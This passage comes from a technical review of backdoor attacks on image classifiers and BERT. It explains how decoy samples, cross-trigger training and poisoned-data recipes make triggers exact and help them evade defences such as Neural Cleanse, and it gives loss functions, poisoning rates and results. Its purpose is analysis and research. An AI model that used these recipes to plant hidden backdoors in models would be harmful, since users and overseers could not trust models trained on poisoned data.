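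Such a faint trigger is hard for the network to learn, and Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training made it imprecise. They therefore use a standard adversarial attack to push pictures from their true label to the target label. These pictures then serve as negative examples in a contrastive loss, a training objective that compares the network's internal representations of different pictures. This is meant to stop the network from relying on the attack's changes, so that it relies on the colour reduction instead.

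BppAttack's negatives serve much the same purpose as WaNet's decoys, but they are made from normal pictures rather than by adding jitter to the trigger. Each picture is moved towards the target label by whatever small change works, which need not resemble BppAttack's trigger, reduced colour depth. Training on these negatives directly attacks the shortcuts that Neural Cleanse looks for, which are small changes that lead to the target label.

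The effect on Neural Cleanse was the same as in WaNet. On CIFAR-10, the anomaly index was above the threshold of 2 for a network trained the ordinary way and below it for one trained with the negatives. The two networks differed in both loss and training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. But it suggests that a network can pass Neural Cleanse without being trained on near misses of its trigger, which makes the WaNet ablation weaker evidence that noise mode taught the network the exact warp.

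Wang and colleagues also trained networks on WaNet's warp with their own method. ASR was 99.35% on CIFAR-10 and 98.52% on GTSRB, within 0.3 points of Nguyen and Tran's results. So the network can learn the warp without noise mode's decoys, but Wang and colleagues don't report noise accuracy or an anomaly index for these networks. All 16 WaNet figures in their main comparison match Nguyen and Tran's to the second decimal, so that comparison is not an independent check on WaNet.

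They never tested how exact their own trigger was. They stated that the pixel changes made for one picture should not activate the backdoor on another, but they measured effectiveness only by clean accuracy and ASR.

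## How does cross-trigger training tie a trigger to one image?

WaNet's decoys carry altered versions of a single warp, whereas those of Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack carry intact triggers made for other pictures.

### The generator and the three modes

The attacker trains two networks together: a classifier f, which the customer receives, and a generator g, which the attacker keeps. The generator takes a picture x and returns a trigger g(x), which the attacker blends into the picture through a mask. The attacker has to run each new picture through the generator to attack it, so using the same printed sticker on every stop sign would not work.

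Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a picture x with true label y, and pick a second picture x′ at random.
2. Generate a trigger for each, g(x) and g(x′).
3. Choose a mode at random. In attack mode, the classifier sees x with its own trigger and the label is the target label, c. In cross-trigger mode, it sees x with the trigger made for x′ and the label is y. In clean mode, it sees x alone, again with label y.
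4. Compute the loss and adjust both networks to reduce it.

Writing B(x, g(x)) for picture x with trigger g(x) on it, the average loss for a pair of pictures is

ρb·ℓ(f(B(x, g(x))), c) + ρc·ℓ(f(B(x, g(x′))), y) + (1 − ρb − ρc)·ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·Ldiv

The first three terms correspond to the attack, cross-trigger and clean modes, and Ldiv is a diversity loss that keeps the triggers different from one another. Nguyen and Tran set ρb and ρc to 0.1 and λ to 1. Each pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures therefore uses about 5,000 attack pictures, 5,000 decoys and 40,000 clean pictures.

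The classifier and the generator minimize the same loss, so training changes both when the classifier mistakenly gives a decoy the target label. The change to the generator reduces the effect that the trigger for x′ has on x.

The mask also needs limits, because a generator that can cover the whole picture could paint over it. trojanvision's *dynamic*, a public reimplementation of the attack, trains a separate mask generator for 25 passes through the data and penalizes large mask values.

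### Why the triggers need a push apart

The diversity loss is

Ldiv = ‖x − x′‖/‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The diversity loss is large when two different images get similar triggers, and it grows without limit as the triggers become identical. Nguyen and Tran removed this loss and cross-trigger mode one at a time on CIFAR-10 to see what each contributes.

Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every picture. Attack mode and cross-trigger mode then gave the classifier identical inputs with different labels, and training failed, with clean accuracy, attack success rate and cross-trigger accuracy all stuck at 10%. The conflicting labels don't fully explain this failure, because they affect only the 20% of training pictures that carry a trigger, and a network could in principle still have learned to classify the rest. Joint training evidently became unstable as well.

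Without cross-trigger mode, the triggers still varied, and clean accuracy and ASR were as good as before. But a trigger made for one picture worked on any other, and Neural Cleanse gave the network an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize the generator's style of pattern, which was enough to fit every training example. Varying the triggers is therefore not enough to tie each one to its picture. When Nguyen and Tran removed both parts, the attack became an ordinary BadNets backdoor with one pattern for all pictures.

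*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that the full attack's triggers differ from picture to picture in practice. It tests a defence that compares suspicious regions of a picture with stored representations of triggers. The defence cut the ASR of a single fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 from 97.17% to 3.30%, but cut that of input-aware triggers only from 98.12% to 16.34%. According to the paper, this is because triggers made for one picture are less likely to match a stored one.

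Nguyen and Tran's formal definition is stricter than the training can enforce. It requires f(B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ))) = yᵢ for every pair of different pictures, so that a trigger made for one picture never works on another. But the diversity loss allows nearly identical triggers for nearly identical pictures, such as neighbouring video frames. Swapping two such triggers barely changes either picture, so a network whose output varies gradually would still return the target label.

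### How well the triggers stay with their pictures

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack with one target label per dataset. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the drop from clean accuracy to cross-trigger accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Cross-trigger accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 | 6.5 |
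| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 | 2.5 |

The attack test and the cross-trigger test use the same pictures and pool of triggers, and differ only in how they pair them. A classifier that responded only to the trigger would therefore fire about equally often in both tests. These classifiers fired on more than 99% of the matched pairs and gave the true label to most of the mismatched ones, so their output must depend on the pairing.

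They also did this on test pictures with triggers that had not appeared in training, so they had not just memorized a list of pairs. But Feng and colleagues point out that training already exposes the classifier to a wide range of triggers from this attack. The test triggers come from the same generator as the training triggers.

The pairing could still be quite coarse. If the CIFAR-10 classifier checked only whether the trigger came from an image of the same class, a trigger from a random image would pass about one time in ten, and cross-trigger accuracy would be roughly 8.5 points below clean accuracy. The actual drop was 6.5 points. On MNIST, the same calculation gives a drop of about 9 points, while the actual drop was 4.3. The classifiers therefore use more than the class, but on CIFAR-10 the difference is only about 2 points.

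If the backdoor caused the whole 6.5-point drop, it fired on about 7.6% of mismatched pictures from outside the target class, or roughly one in thirteen. A classifier could achieve that rate by sorting pictures into thirteen equally common kinds and accepting any trigger made for a picture of the same kind. Some of the lost points are probably ordinary mistakes, so the real rule may distinguish pictures much more finely. But a cross-trigger accuracy of 88% doesn't establish that each trigger works on only one picture.

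More decoys make the pairing stricter. When Nguyen and Tran raised ρc from 0.025 to 0.5, cross-trigger accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy also rose when they increased the share of attack pictures, which surprised them. One possible reason is that a classifier learns a match from both correct and incorrect pairs, so extra examples of either kind help.

### Why a match is harder to detect than a pattern

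A network can detect a fixed patch by comparing one region of the picture with a stored template and firing when they are similar enough, regardless of the rest of the picture. With input-aware triggers, the same pattern has to produce the target label on one picture and the true label on another, so matching a template isn't enough.

Suppose there are two kinds of picture, A and B, with triggers a and b. The backdoor should fire on A with a and on B with b, but not on A with b or B with a. A network can't do this by giving each kind of picture and each trigger a score, adding the two, and firing when the total passes a threshold. The totals for the two correct pairs add up to the same number as the totals for the two wrong pairs, because both sums contain all four scores once. So no choice of scores can put both correct pairs above the threshold and both wrong pairs below it.

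The network needs features that respond to combinations, such as "A with a". If there are many kinds of picture, it could learn a separate feature for each combination, or it could summarize the picture and compare the summary with what the trigger encodes. It also has to recover both the picture and the trigger from a single blended image, in which the trigger hides part of the picture it should match.

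Requiring two triggers at once is an easier problem. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots. The backdoor should fire only when the robot starts in a certain pose and the camera image contains a certain faint pattern. Training again uses three modes. In a poisoned episode, 58% of frames have both triggers and a false action, 21% have only the pose, and 21% have only half of the image pattern. The last two groups are decoys and keep their correct actions. Adding the triggers' scores is enough for this rule, because the threshold can be higher than either score alone and lower than their sum.

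Nguyen and Tran used GradCam, a tool that highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, to look for signs that their network matches triggers to images. The highlights fell on the trigger for BadNets and two other attacks but spread over the picture for their own attack. They explain that their network has to match the trigger to the picture's content, which makes both equally important. This evidence is consistent with the argument above, but it comes from a few example pictures, and spread-out highlights don't show what the network compares.

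### How much of this needs a backdoor?

In the matching account, the classifier ties a trigger to its image, but the generator may also be partly responsible. It takes the whole image as input, so it can tailor the trigger to push that image towards the target label. A trigger tailored to one image may well fail on another, even if the classifier doesn't compare the trigger with the image.

A conference reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's paper raised a similar objection, asking what the dynamic backdoor adds when adversarial attacks already find a different small change for each image without tampering with training. The reviewer remained unconvinced after the authors' reply.

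In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and then trained an input-aware generator against it. The generator's triggers produced the target label 59.7% of the time, although nobody had put a backdoor into the network's weights. The figure was 81.5% on a network design they had chosen for its vulnerability to such triggers. When they kept the generator fixed and retrained the ResNet-18 from scratch on clean data, the same triggers still worked 31.2% of the time, so some of them must use features that networks commonly learn from CIFAR-10.

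Nguyen and Tran's 99.3% is much higher, so implanting a backdoor clearly helps. The difference is only a rough measure of how much it helps, because the two figures come from different training runs and Pang and colleagues may have trained their generator too briefly to get its best result. They also don't report cross-trigger accuracy. If their triggers rarely worked on other images, a high cross-trigger accuracy would be weaker evidence that the classifier in the input-aware attack had learned to match triggers to images.

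### The right picture with a slightly wrong trigger

Cross-trigger decoys pair a complete trigger with the wrong image and train the backdoor not to fire. They never pair the right image with a slightly damaged trigger, so the loss doesn't penalize firing in that case. The backdoor can therefore learn to ignore a trigger on the wrong image but still fire on the right image when the trigger is slightly altered.

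The high ASR on smoothed pictures suggests this, although Nguyen and Tran were testing whether simple filters would stop the attack. The stronger of their two smoothing filters cut clean accuracy from 94.65% to 35.24% without lowering ASR. When they reduced the colour depth, ASR was 98.76% at 3 bits and 89.94% at 1 bit.

These filters change the picture as well as the trigger, which makes the result harder to interpret. Heavily smoothed pictures might be classified as the target label, "airplane", even without a trigger, and Nguyen and Tran don't report how many were. They also don't report cross-trigger accuracy after smoothing. If it stayed high, the classifier would still be matching triggers to pictures despite the blur, but if it collapsed, the high ASR would be weak evidence of tolerance.

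Qiu and colleagues measured tolerance of altered triggers directly with their exclusivity score. They tested the input-aware attack as a baseline, then added their own incomplete-trigger decoys. A third version also included a loss that separates complete from incomplete triggers inside the network. The table gives exclusivity as a percentage.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | 200-class pictures |
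|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware attack | 6.18 | 14.84 | 38.19 |
| With incomplete-trigger decoys | 29.67 | 48.89 | 55.19 |
| With decoys and extra loss | 36.71 | 75.07 | 89.26 |

The 6.18% can show that cross-trigger training leaves the trigger itself loose only if the baseline included cross-trigger mode, and Qiu and colleagues don't state whether it did. They describe a seven-layer generator trained from scratch and a poisoning rate of 2%, but no cross-trigger decoys. Their public code covers only the BadNets version. An implementation of the attack would normally include the mode, and trojanvision applies it to 10% of inputs by default, but a baseline built around a poisoning rate alone could easily have left it out. The 6.18% would then come from an attack whose triggers work on any picture.

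The score is also suspiciously low for either version. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, an exclusivity of 6.18% for a trigger of at least 100 values, each between 0 and 1, means that the search typically still got the target label after changing the trigger by more than 99% of the largest possible amount. Such a change leaves hardly anything of the original trigger. The search may have been finding new adversarial patterns, like those Pang and colleagues' generator found on a network with no backdoor, rather than variants of the trigger.

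The improvement from incomplete-trigger decoys is easier to interpret, because Qiu and colleagues ran the same search on all three versions. Exclusivity rose on every dataset, so the decoys added a constraint that the baseline lacked, whether or not the baseline included cross-trigger mode. On CIFAR-10, ASR fell from 99.93% to 97.04% when they added the decoys alone, and recovered to 99.56% when they also added the extra loss.

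## Can decoys in a poisoned image dataset make the trigger exact?

Nguyen and Tran's attacker runs the training and can make fresh decoys for every pass through the data. An attacker who controls only the dataset has to use a fixed set. Fixed decoys can still make a trigger more exact, but only in the ways they differ from the attack pictures, which carry the trigger and the target label. Decoys with a damaged trigger narrow the range of patterns that set off the backdoor, while decoys with an intact trigger on other classes narrow the range of pictures on which it works. Decoys that carry the same trigger as the attack pictures, on the same mix of classes, weaken the backdoor without making it more exact.

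### Triggers with missing pieces

Qiu and colleagues' method, BELT (Backdoor Exclusivity Lifting), adds attack pictures with the complete trigger to a clean dataset, along with decoys that lack a random 20% of the trigger and keep their true labels. For a 6×6-pixel patch, each decoy lacks about seven of the 36 pixels, and the missing pixels differ from one decoy to the next. The attacker adds equal numbers of decoys and attack pictures, or about 250 of each among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures at the 1% poisoning rate that Qiu and colleagues use for patches.

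Anyone who trains a network on this dataset minimizes the two sums of ordinary poisoning plus a third for the decoys:

sum over clean pictures of ℓ(f(x), y) + sum over attack pictures of ℓ(f(xₐ), t) + sum over decoys of ℓ(f(x_d), y)

Here xₐ is an attack picture and x_d is a decoy. The attacker doesn't have to change the training objective, because ordinary training already adds up the penalties for every picture in the dataset.

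To see what the third sum does, suppose a network gives one point for each correct pixel of the patch and fires when the total passes a threshold. Real networks don't count pixels this neatly. A complete patch scores 36 points and a decoy about 29. Without decoys, a threshold of 15 fits the training data as well as one of 35, but adding decoys means the threshold has to be at least 29. A patch with two missing pixels scores 34, so it may still activate the backdoor.

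A training-control attacker can add a further term, which Qiu and colleagues call the momentum centre loss. For each class i, the attacker keeps a centre Cᵢ, which is a running average of the network's internal features for clean pictures of that class:

Cᵢ ← 0.99·Cᵢ + 0.01·aᵢ

Here aᵢ stands for the features of the latest clean picture of class i, read from the last convolutional layer. Writing A(x) for the features of any picture x, the extra loss is

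sum over attack pictures of ‖A(xₐ) − C_t‖² + sum over decoys of ‖A(x_d) − C_y‖²

with each squared distance averaged over the features. The attacker adds this loss to the three sums above with a weight of 1 by default. It pulls attack pictures towards the centre of the target class and decoys towards the centre of their true class. Two copies of the same photograph that differ in only seven pixels therefore have to end up far apart inside the network. Only clean pictures determine the centres, so the triggers can't drag them out of place.

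### How much more exact did the triggers become?

Besides the input-aware attack, Qiu and colleagues tested BELT on three triggers. The first was the BadNets patch of random pixels. The second was a cartoon blended into the whole photograph at 20% opacity. The third, from an attack called ISSBA, was a faint noise pattern that a neural network generates separately for each photograph. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages.

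| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 93.17 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| Patch | With decoys | 94.85 | 99.98 | 84.55 |
| Patch | Decoys and centre loss | 94.62 | 100.00 | 87.09 |
| Blended | Ordinary | 95.28 | 99.79 | 0.99 |
| Blended | With decoys | 94.48 | 98.47 | 16.18 |
| Blended | Decoys and centre loss | 94.61 | 99.14 | 20.06 |
| ISSBA | Ordinary | 94.80 | 99.03 | 21.98 |
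| ISSBA | With decoys | 95.16 | 97.57 | 23.73 |
| ISSBA | Decoys and centre loss | 94.13 | 99.97 | 27.33 |

The decoys hardly affected the attack success rate (ASR). The largest fall was 1.5 points, for ISSBA. Clean accuracy changed by up to two points in either direction across the three datasets, and a network without a backdoor scored 94.69% on CIFAR-10. Qiu and colleagues report one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so these small differences may be due to chance.

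The decoys raised exclusivity in every case, most for the patch and least for ISSBA. On German traffic signs, exclusivity rose from 0% to 84.14% for the patch, from 3.92% to 20.70% for the blended trigger and from 23.34% to 25.76% for ISSBA. On a 200-class image dataset, it rose from 34.01% to 67.19% for the patch, from 29.27% to 49.22% for the blended trigger and from 43.00% to 46.66% for ISSBA.

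By Qiu and colleagues' formula, the largest alteration to the blended trigger that still worked on CIFAR-10 became only about 1.5% smaller, compared with the 14% calculated earlier for the patch. They stress that the blended trigger's exclusivity rose many times over, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.99% to 16.18%. The 1.5% figure assumes that the trigger's values range from 0 to 0.2, which makes the exponent in the formula 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11.

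The decoys may have done more for the blended trigger than this figure suggests, because the exclusivity search can produce the target label without using the backdoor. Abad and colleagues ran a standard adversarial attack on a CIFAR-10 network with a blended backdoor. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, it produced the target label 97% of the time. The exclusivity search can change a blended trigger by up to 51 steps, and an ISSBA trigger by up to about 25. Changes that large can probably produce the target label with little help from the backdoor, so decoys are unlikely to bring the score near 100% unless they also protect the network against adversarial attacks.

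The patch result is better evidence that decoys work, because the search can change only 36 pixels in that case. It still doesn't cover shifted patches, because neither the decoys nor the search include them.

### Which decoys work best?

Qiu and colleagues trained networks with different shares of the patch missing from the decoys. At 100%, the decoys are clean pictures, so this amounts to ordinary backdoor training. Exclusivity rose gradually as the missing share fell. The researchers explain that decoys with less missing are closer to the real trigger. This fits the simplified network above, where decoys that lack only two pixels instead of seven raise the minimum threshold from 29 to 34. The missing share can't fall to zero, because the decoys would then be attack pictures with contradictory labels.

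They also compared three ways of altering the patch. Hiding 20% of it gave an exclusivity of 84.55%. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel value gave 80.05%, and replacing the patch with a fresh one, drawn at random from the same distribution, gave 58.43%.

Hiding pixels did better than adding noise, but by too little to mean much. With the values reconstructed earlier for this patch, the three scores convert to largest working alterations of about 6.5 for hiding, 6.7 for noise and 7.1 for fresh patches, compared with 7.8 without decoys. The gap between hiding and noise is about 0.17, which is less than the 0.2 by which Qiu and colleagues' own figures for hidden pixels differ. Fresh patches do seem to be worse decoys. Qiu and colleagues prefer hiding pixels partly because it is hard to know how much noise to add.

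The distances also show that decoys don't restrict firing to patches close to the trigger. On the same scale, a patch with noise is about 1 from the original, a patch with hidden pixels about 2 or 3, and a fresh patch about 4. Yet all three networks fired on some patch more than 6 away. The decoys changed the patch at random, whereas the exclusivity search looks for the combination of changes that least affects the network's response. A patch has 108 colour values, so 250 decoys leave many combinations uncovered.

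The score may be too pessimistic about accidental activation, because a smudge or a stray sticker is more like a random alteration than an optimized one. Counting how often the network fires on patches with missing pixels, before and after training on decoys, would measure this more directly, but Qiu and colleagues don't report that count.

### The right trigger on the wrong class

BELT's patch works on any picture, but Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, use decoys to restrict a backdoor to pictures of one class, the source class. In their example, a trigger makes a face recognition system identify a crooked system administrator as the chief executive, but has no effect on anyone else who wears it. They call this a targeted contamination attack (TaCT), and a data-only attacker can carry it out.

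Taking all the attack pictures from one class is not enough to restrict the backdoor to that class. Tang and colleagues put a small box on 200 pictures of one type of German traffic sign, 0.5% of the training set, and gave them the target label. The network then gave the target label to 99.6% of triggered signs of that type, but also to 54.6% of triggered signs across all types. When they pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class, the network gave 98.7% of them the target label, so it had largely learned to recognize the box and ignore the sign.

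Increasing the number of attack pictures of the same type to 2,000 made this worse, raising the share across all types to 67.1%. Spreading 2,000 pictures over ten types of sign instead raised it to 95.8%.

TaCT adds decoys, which are pictures of other classes that carry the exact trigger but keep their true labels. The table gives the results for one source class, with attack pictures making up 2% of the training set (about 800). The last two columns give the share of triggered pictures that the network misclassified.

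| Decoys, share of training set | Approximate number | Clean accuracy | Source class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
| 0.2% | 80 | 96.0% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 96.8% | 96.3% | 5.7% |
| 1.0% | 400 | 96.5% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

Without decoys, a similar number of attack pictures made the backdoor fire on roughly 60% of triggered signs across all types. Adding about 40 decoys cut the rate for other classes to 12.1%, with almost no loss on the source class. This small number may be enough because the network already recognizes the box and the type of sign, so it only has to learn to require both. That rule is easy to learn, as in the attack on robots that needs two triggers.

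Beyond 0.6%, extra decoys made no difference, and the rate for other classes stayed at 4.7% or 4.8%. The networks misclassify about 3.5% of clean signs, so if the rate counts every wrong label, ordinary mistakes rather than the backdoor could account for most of it.

Even with this average, the trigger could often work in some classes. In the networks that Tang and colleagues built to test defences, all 400 decoys came from two of the 42 other classes. They don't report separate rates for classes with and without decoys, so it is unclear how well the restriction carries over to classes without them.

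TaCT doesn't train the network to respond only to the exact pattern. Its decoys carry the same trigger as its attack pictures, so a network that reacts to anything like a box on a sign of the source class fits all the training data. TaCT therefore stops the exact trigger from working on other classes, but altered triggers may still work on the source class. Tang and colleagues didn't test damaged boxes. BELT stops altered triggers from working but leaves the exact one active on every class. An attacker could combine the two methods, much as Qiu and colleagues raised the exclusivity of the input-aware attack by adding their decoys to it.

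*CASSOCK* (2022) modifies TaCT by using a transparent trigger in the attack pictures and an opaque one in the decoys, and reports better attack performance than earlier attacks of this kind. This is probably because a network that ignores a strong trigger on other classes will usually ignore a weak one on them too. But the training data contain no source-class pictures with the opaque trigger, so the backdoor may or may not fire on them.

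### The right trigger with a wrong one beside it

An experiment in *LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) shows how closely decoys have to match the near-triggers that shouldn't set off the backdoor. The attack divides the pictures of one class into groups and gives each group its own trigger, which should work only on that group. The groups can be based on visible traits, such as hair colour or glasses in photographs of faces, or on internal features of a network that people can't interpret. Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training, but the lesson about decoys also applies to poisoned datasets.

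When the poisoned data contained only attack pictures, any trigger worked on pictures from any group. Cheng and colleagues added decoys that each carried one wrong trigger and kept their true label. After that, a wrong trigger alone no longer fired the backdoor, but the backdoor still fired if a picture carried both its own group's trigger and a wrong one.

This makes sense because the decoys taught the network that a wrong trigger has no effect, but not that it should cancel the right one. To teach that, Cheng and colleagues had to train on combinations of triggers. With n triggers, each group has 2ⁿ − 2 wrong sets of one or more triggers, which is 14 for the four groups in their CIFAR-10 example. That number roughly doubles with each extra group, and they found that training on all the combinations would be too slow and would unbalance the dataset.

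BELT's decoys leave a similar gap. They train the network to ignore an incomplete patch, but not to ignore a complete patch with something extra beside it. An attacker may not mind, since a real photograph nearly always contains other things besides the trigger.

One defence that Abad and colleagues tested trains a backdoored network further on pictures that carry the original trigger and a true label, in effect using the attacker's trigger as a decoy. Other patterns often still activated the backdoor afterwards. Abad and colleagues didn't test networks trained on BELT's, TaCT's or Cheng and colleagues' decoys, so it isn't clear how many optimized patterns those decoys would stop from working.

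### Decoys that weaken the trigger

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, also train on pictures that carry a trigger but keep their true labels. They use these "regularization samples" to hide the attack pictures rather than to make the trigger exact. Some defences look for attack pictures in the network's internal features, where they often form a separate cluster within the target class. Qi and colleagues think this cluster forms because the network responds strongly to the trigger and uses a rule that has little to do with the rest of the picture.

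The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker puts a weakened trigger on some pictures chosen at random from all classes.
2. Each of these pictures keeps its true label with probability η, and otherwise gets the target label.
3. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor with a stronger trigger than any in the training data.

In Adaptive-Blend, η is one half. The full trigger is an image blended in at 20% opacity. For training, the attacker reduces the opacity to 15%, cuts the trigger into 16 tiles and blends a random half of them into each training picture. In Adaptive-Patch, η is two thirds. Each training picture carries one of four partly transparent patches, and the attacker later activates the backdoor with two opaque patches together. On CIFAR-10, both versions use 150 attack pictures. Adaptive-Blend adds 150 decoys, and Adaptive-Patch adds 300.

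The decoys carry the same kind of trigger as the attack pictures, so no rule about the pattern can tell them apart. Suppose the network also can't remember individual pictures, and gives the target label a probability p whenever it sees the weakened trigger. If it gives the rest of the probability to the true label, its average penalty is

−(1 − η)·log p − η·log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = 1 − η, so the best response to the weakened trigger is p = 1/2 in Adaptive-Blend and p = 1/3 in Adaptive-Patch. A very strong response to the trigger would raise the loss, because the network would get all the decoys wrong. The network can do better than p = 1 − η only by using other details of each picture to predict its label. Its internal features then mix the trigger with the picture's content, as Qi and colleagues intended.

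This penalizes the link between the trigger and the target label without favouring an exact trigger. The training never contrasts a correct pattern with a slightly wrong one, and the attack relies on the network responding to a full trigger that was absent from training. When Qi and colleagues used the same blended trigger in training and testing, ASR was 52.1%, close to the 50% the calculation suggests. With a weakened trigger in training and the full one in testing, ASR was 76.5%. Leaving out the decoys as well raised it to 89.0%.

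More decoys weakened the attack further, and ASR fell to 56.5% with 450 of them.

Qi and colleagues also tried different test triggers on a network trained with Adaptive-Patch to see whether a weaker trigger would get past a filter on incoming pictures. The results also show how the backdoor responds to altered triggers.

| Trigger at test time | ASR |
|---|---|
| Two opaque patches | 97.5% |
| A different pair of patches | 86.5% |
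| The first pair at 50% and 70% opacity | 59.7% |
| One patch | 25.6% |

The backdoor fires more often as the trigger gets stronger. Each training image carried only one patch, yet a single patch works much less often than a pair. An exact backdoor would fire on the pattern used in training and stop firing as that pattern changed in any direction. Adaptive-Patch reduces the response to faint and partial triggers but doesn't eliminate it, and stronger triggers still work.

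The decoys in both BELT and Adaptive-Blend carry a trigger with pieces missing and keep their true labels. In BELT, the attack images have the complete trigger, so the network can use missing pieces to determine which label to give. It can't do this in Adaptive-Blend, because the attack images lack pieces too. The decoys alone therefore aren't enough to predict whether a backdoor will become more exact.

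### Look-alike objects

Near-triggers matter most in practice when the trigger is a physical object, because people wear things that look like it. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They used the photographs to put backdoors in face recognition networks, assuming a data-only attacker. When attack pictures made up a quarter of the training data, six of the seven objects had an ASR of at least 98% on one standard network, while earrings reached only 69%.

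An attacker who uses a bandana as the trigger needs the backdoor to fire in different light and from different angles, so it has to tolerate a lot of variation in the pixels. It should still not fire on other people's headscarves and hats. BELT's exactness concerns individual pixel values, so it would not be much use here.

The supplement to the conference version, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2021), reports how often other objects set off the backdoor. The volunteers wore 26 common accessories, including hats, headbands, masks, scarves and jewellery. In the networks with a bandana backdoor, more than half of these accessories activated it over 50% of the time, with very high rates for headbands and hats.

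Wenger and colleagues then photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled the photographs correctly and added them to the training data. This greatly reduced the false activations from the 26 accessories but did not eliminate them.

This is a fairer test of decoys than most, because it used different kinds of objects for the decoys and the tests. Training on bandanas also made the network less likely to fire on hats and scarves, so decoys can suppress some near-triggers that they don't closely resemble. But the supplement doesn't report the original bandana's ASR after retraining. If that also fell, the decoys may have weakened the backdoor in general, as Qi and colleagues' do, instead of training the network to respond only to the original bandana.

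The sunglasses backdoor was more selective even without deliberately added decoys. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and 14 of 15 other pairs of sunglasses never activated it. Wenger and colleagues traced this selectivity to three volunteers who wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs. Those photographs were correctly labeled and showed something similar to the trigger, so they acted as accidental decoys.

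When Wenger and colleagues removed the three volunteers and trained new networks, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time. The average activation rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%. Removing the volunteers also cut the number of classes from ten to seven, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the glasses. However, this reduction alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

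A data-only attacker may therefore not know how exact a backdoor will be. If the rest of the dataset contains correctly labelled objects that resemble the trigger, the network may learn a narrow rule even without deliberate decoys. Without such objects, the same attack pictures can produce a backdoor that fires on every pair of sunglasses.

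## Do language models learn exact triggers, with or without decoys?

When a text trigger is an ordinary sentence, parts of it can set off the backdoor by accident. Yang and colleagues used decoys to prevent this in 2021. In more recent experiments with larger language models trained without decoys, some models ignored a wrong trigger, but others responded to a single word of the right one.

### Fragments of a sentence

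Yang and colleagues worked with BERT, a 2018 language model that developers adapt to tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. They first tested an older attack, which inserts one fixed sentence into a tenth of the training texts outside the target class and gives those texts the target label. They used three sets of reviews, covering films, products and restaurants, and two sets of online comments labelled for toxic language. The full sentence had an ASR of at least 96% on all five.

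Fragments of the trigger sentence often activated the backdoor too, but their success rates varied widely. The trigger sentences for products and restaurants end with the same phrase, giving the time of the purchase or visit. In the product model, the two test fragments with that phrase activated the backdoor on more than 99% of texts, while the three without it did so on 7% to 45%. In the restaurant model, the fragments with the phrase worked less often, on 43% and 49% of texts, compared with 85% to 99% for the rest.

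So the same base model came to rely on different parts of two similar sentences. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the difference. One possible reason is that restaurant reviewers often mention when they went, so their reviews would contain similar phrases with true labels. These reviews would act as accidental decoys, like the volunteers' glasses in Wenger and colleagues' photographs.

### Leaving out one word at a time

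SOS, Yang and colleagues' own attack, requires all the chosen trigger words to appear, in any order. With three words, the training works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a model on clean data.
2. The attacker inserts all three words at random positions in 10% of the texts outside the target class, and gives these texts the target label.
3. For each of the three possible pairs of words, the attacker inserts the pair into 10% of the texts from every class and keeps the true labels. These texts are the decoys.
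4. The attacker trains the clean model further on the attack texts and decoys. This step changes only the embeddings of the three trigger words, which are the lists of numbers that represent those words at the network's input.

With two equally common classes, this gives six decoys for every attack text, whereas Qiu and colleagues used one decoy per attack picture. Some decoys have to come from the target class, because if the pairs appeared only in negative reviews, the model could learn that a pair of trigger words means "negative", which would be a second backdoor.

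The decoys never contain just one trigger word, and they probably don't need to. Suppose each trigger word adds one point to a score and the backdoor fires above some threshold. The attack texts score three points and the decoys two, so the threshold must lie between two and three, and a text with one trigger word won't reach it either. An attacker with n trigger words would then need only n kinds of decoy, each missing one word. Cheng and colleagues' image attack needed far more because a wrong trigger had to cancel a right one.

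A version with four trigger words supports this. Its decoys always contained three of the words, but three of the five fragments tested on film reviews contained only two. These two-word fragments produced the target label on 7.9% to 11.7% of texts, similar to the 10.1% and 11.9% for the three-word fragments.

The table compares the sentence attack with the three-word version of SOS. The false triggered rate is the average over five fragments, and all figures are percentages.

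| Texts | Sentence: ASR | Sentence: false triggered rate | SOS: ASR | SOS: false triggered rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.97 | 63.85 | 95.66 | 8.35 |
| Product reviews | 99.50 | 55.23 | 99.98 | 4.11 |
| Restaurant reviews | 98.54 | 72.02 | 97.18 | 5.50 |
| Toxic comments (Twitter) | 99.98 | 88.00 | 99.97 | 8.89 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 99.49 | 99.23 | 98.50 | 10.27 |

SOS cut the false triggered rate on every dataset and changed the attack success rate by less than 1.5 points. Performance on clean texts stayed within 0.1 points of a model with no backdoor.

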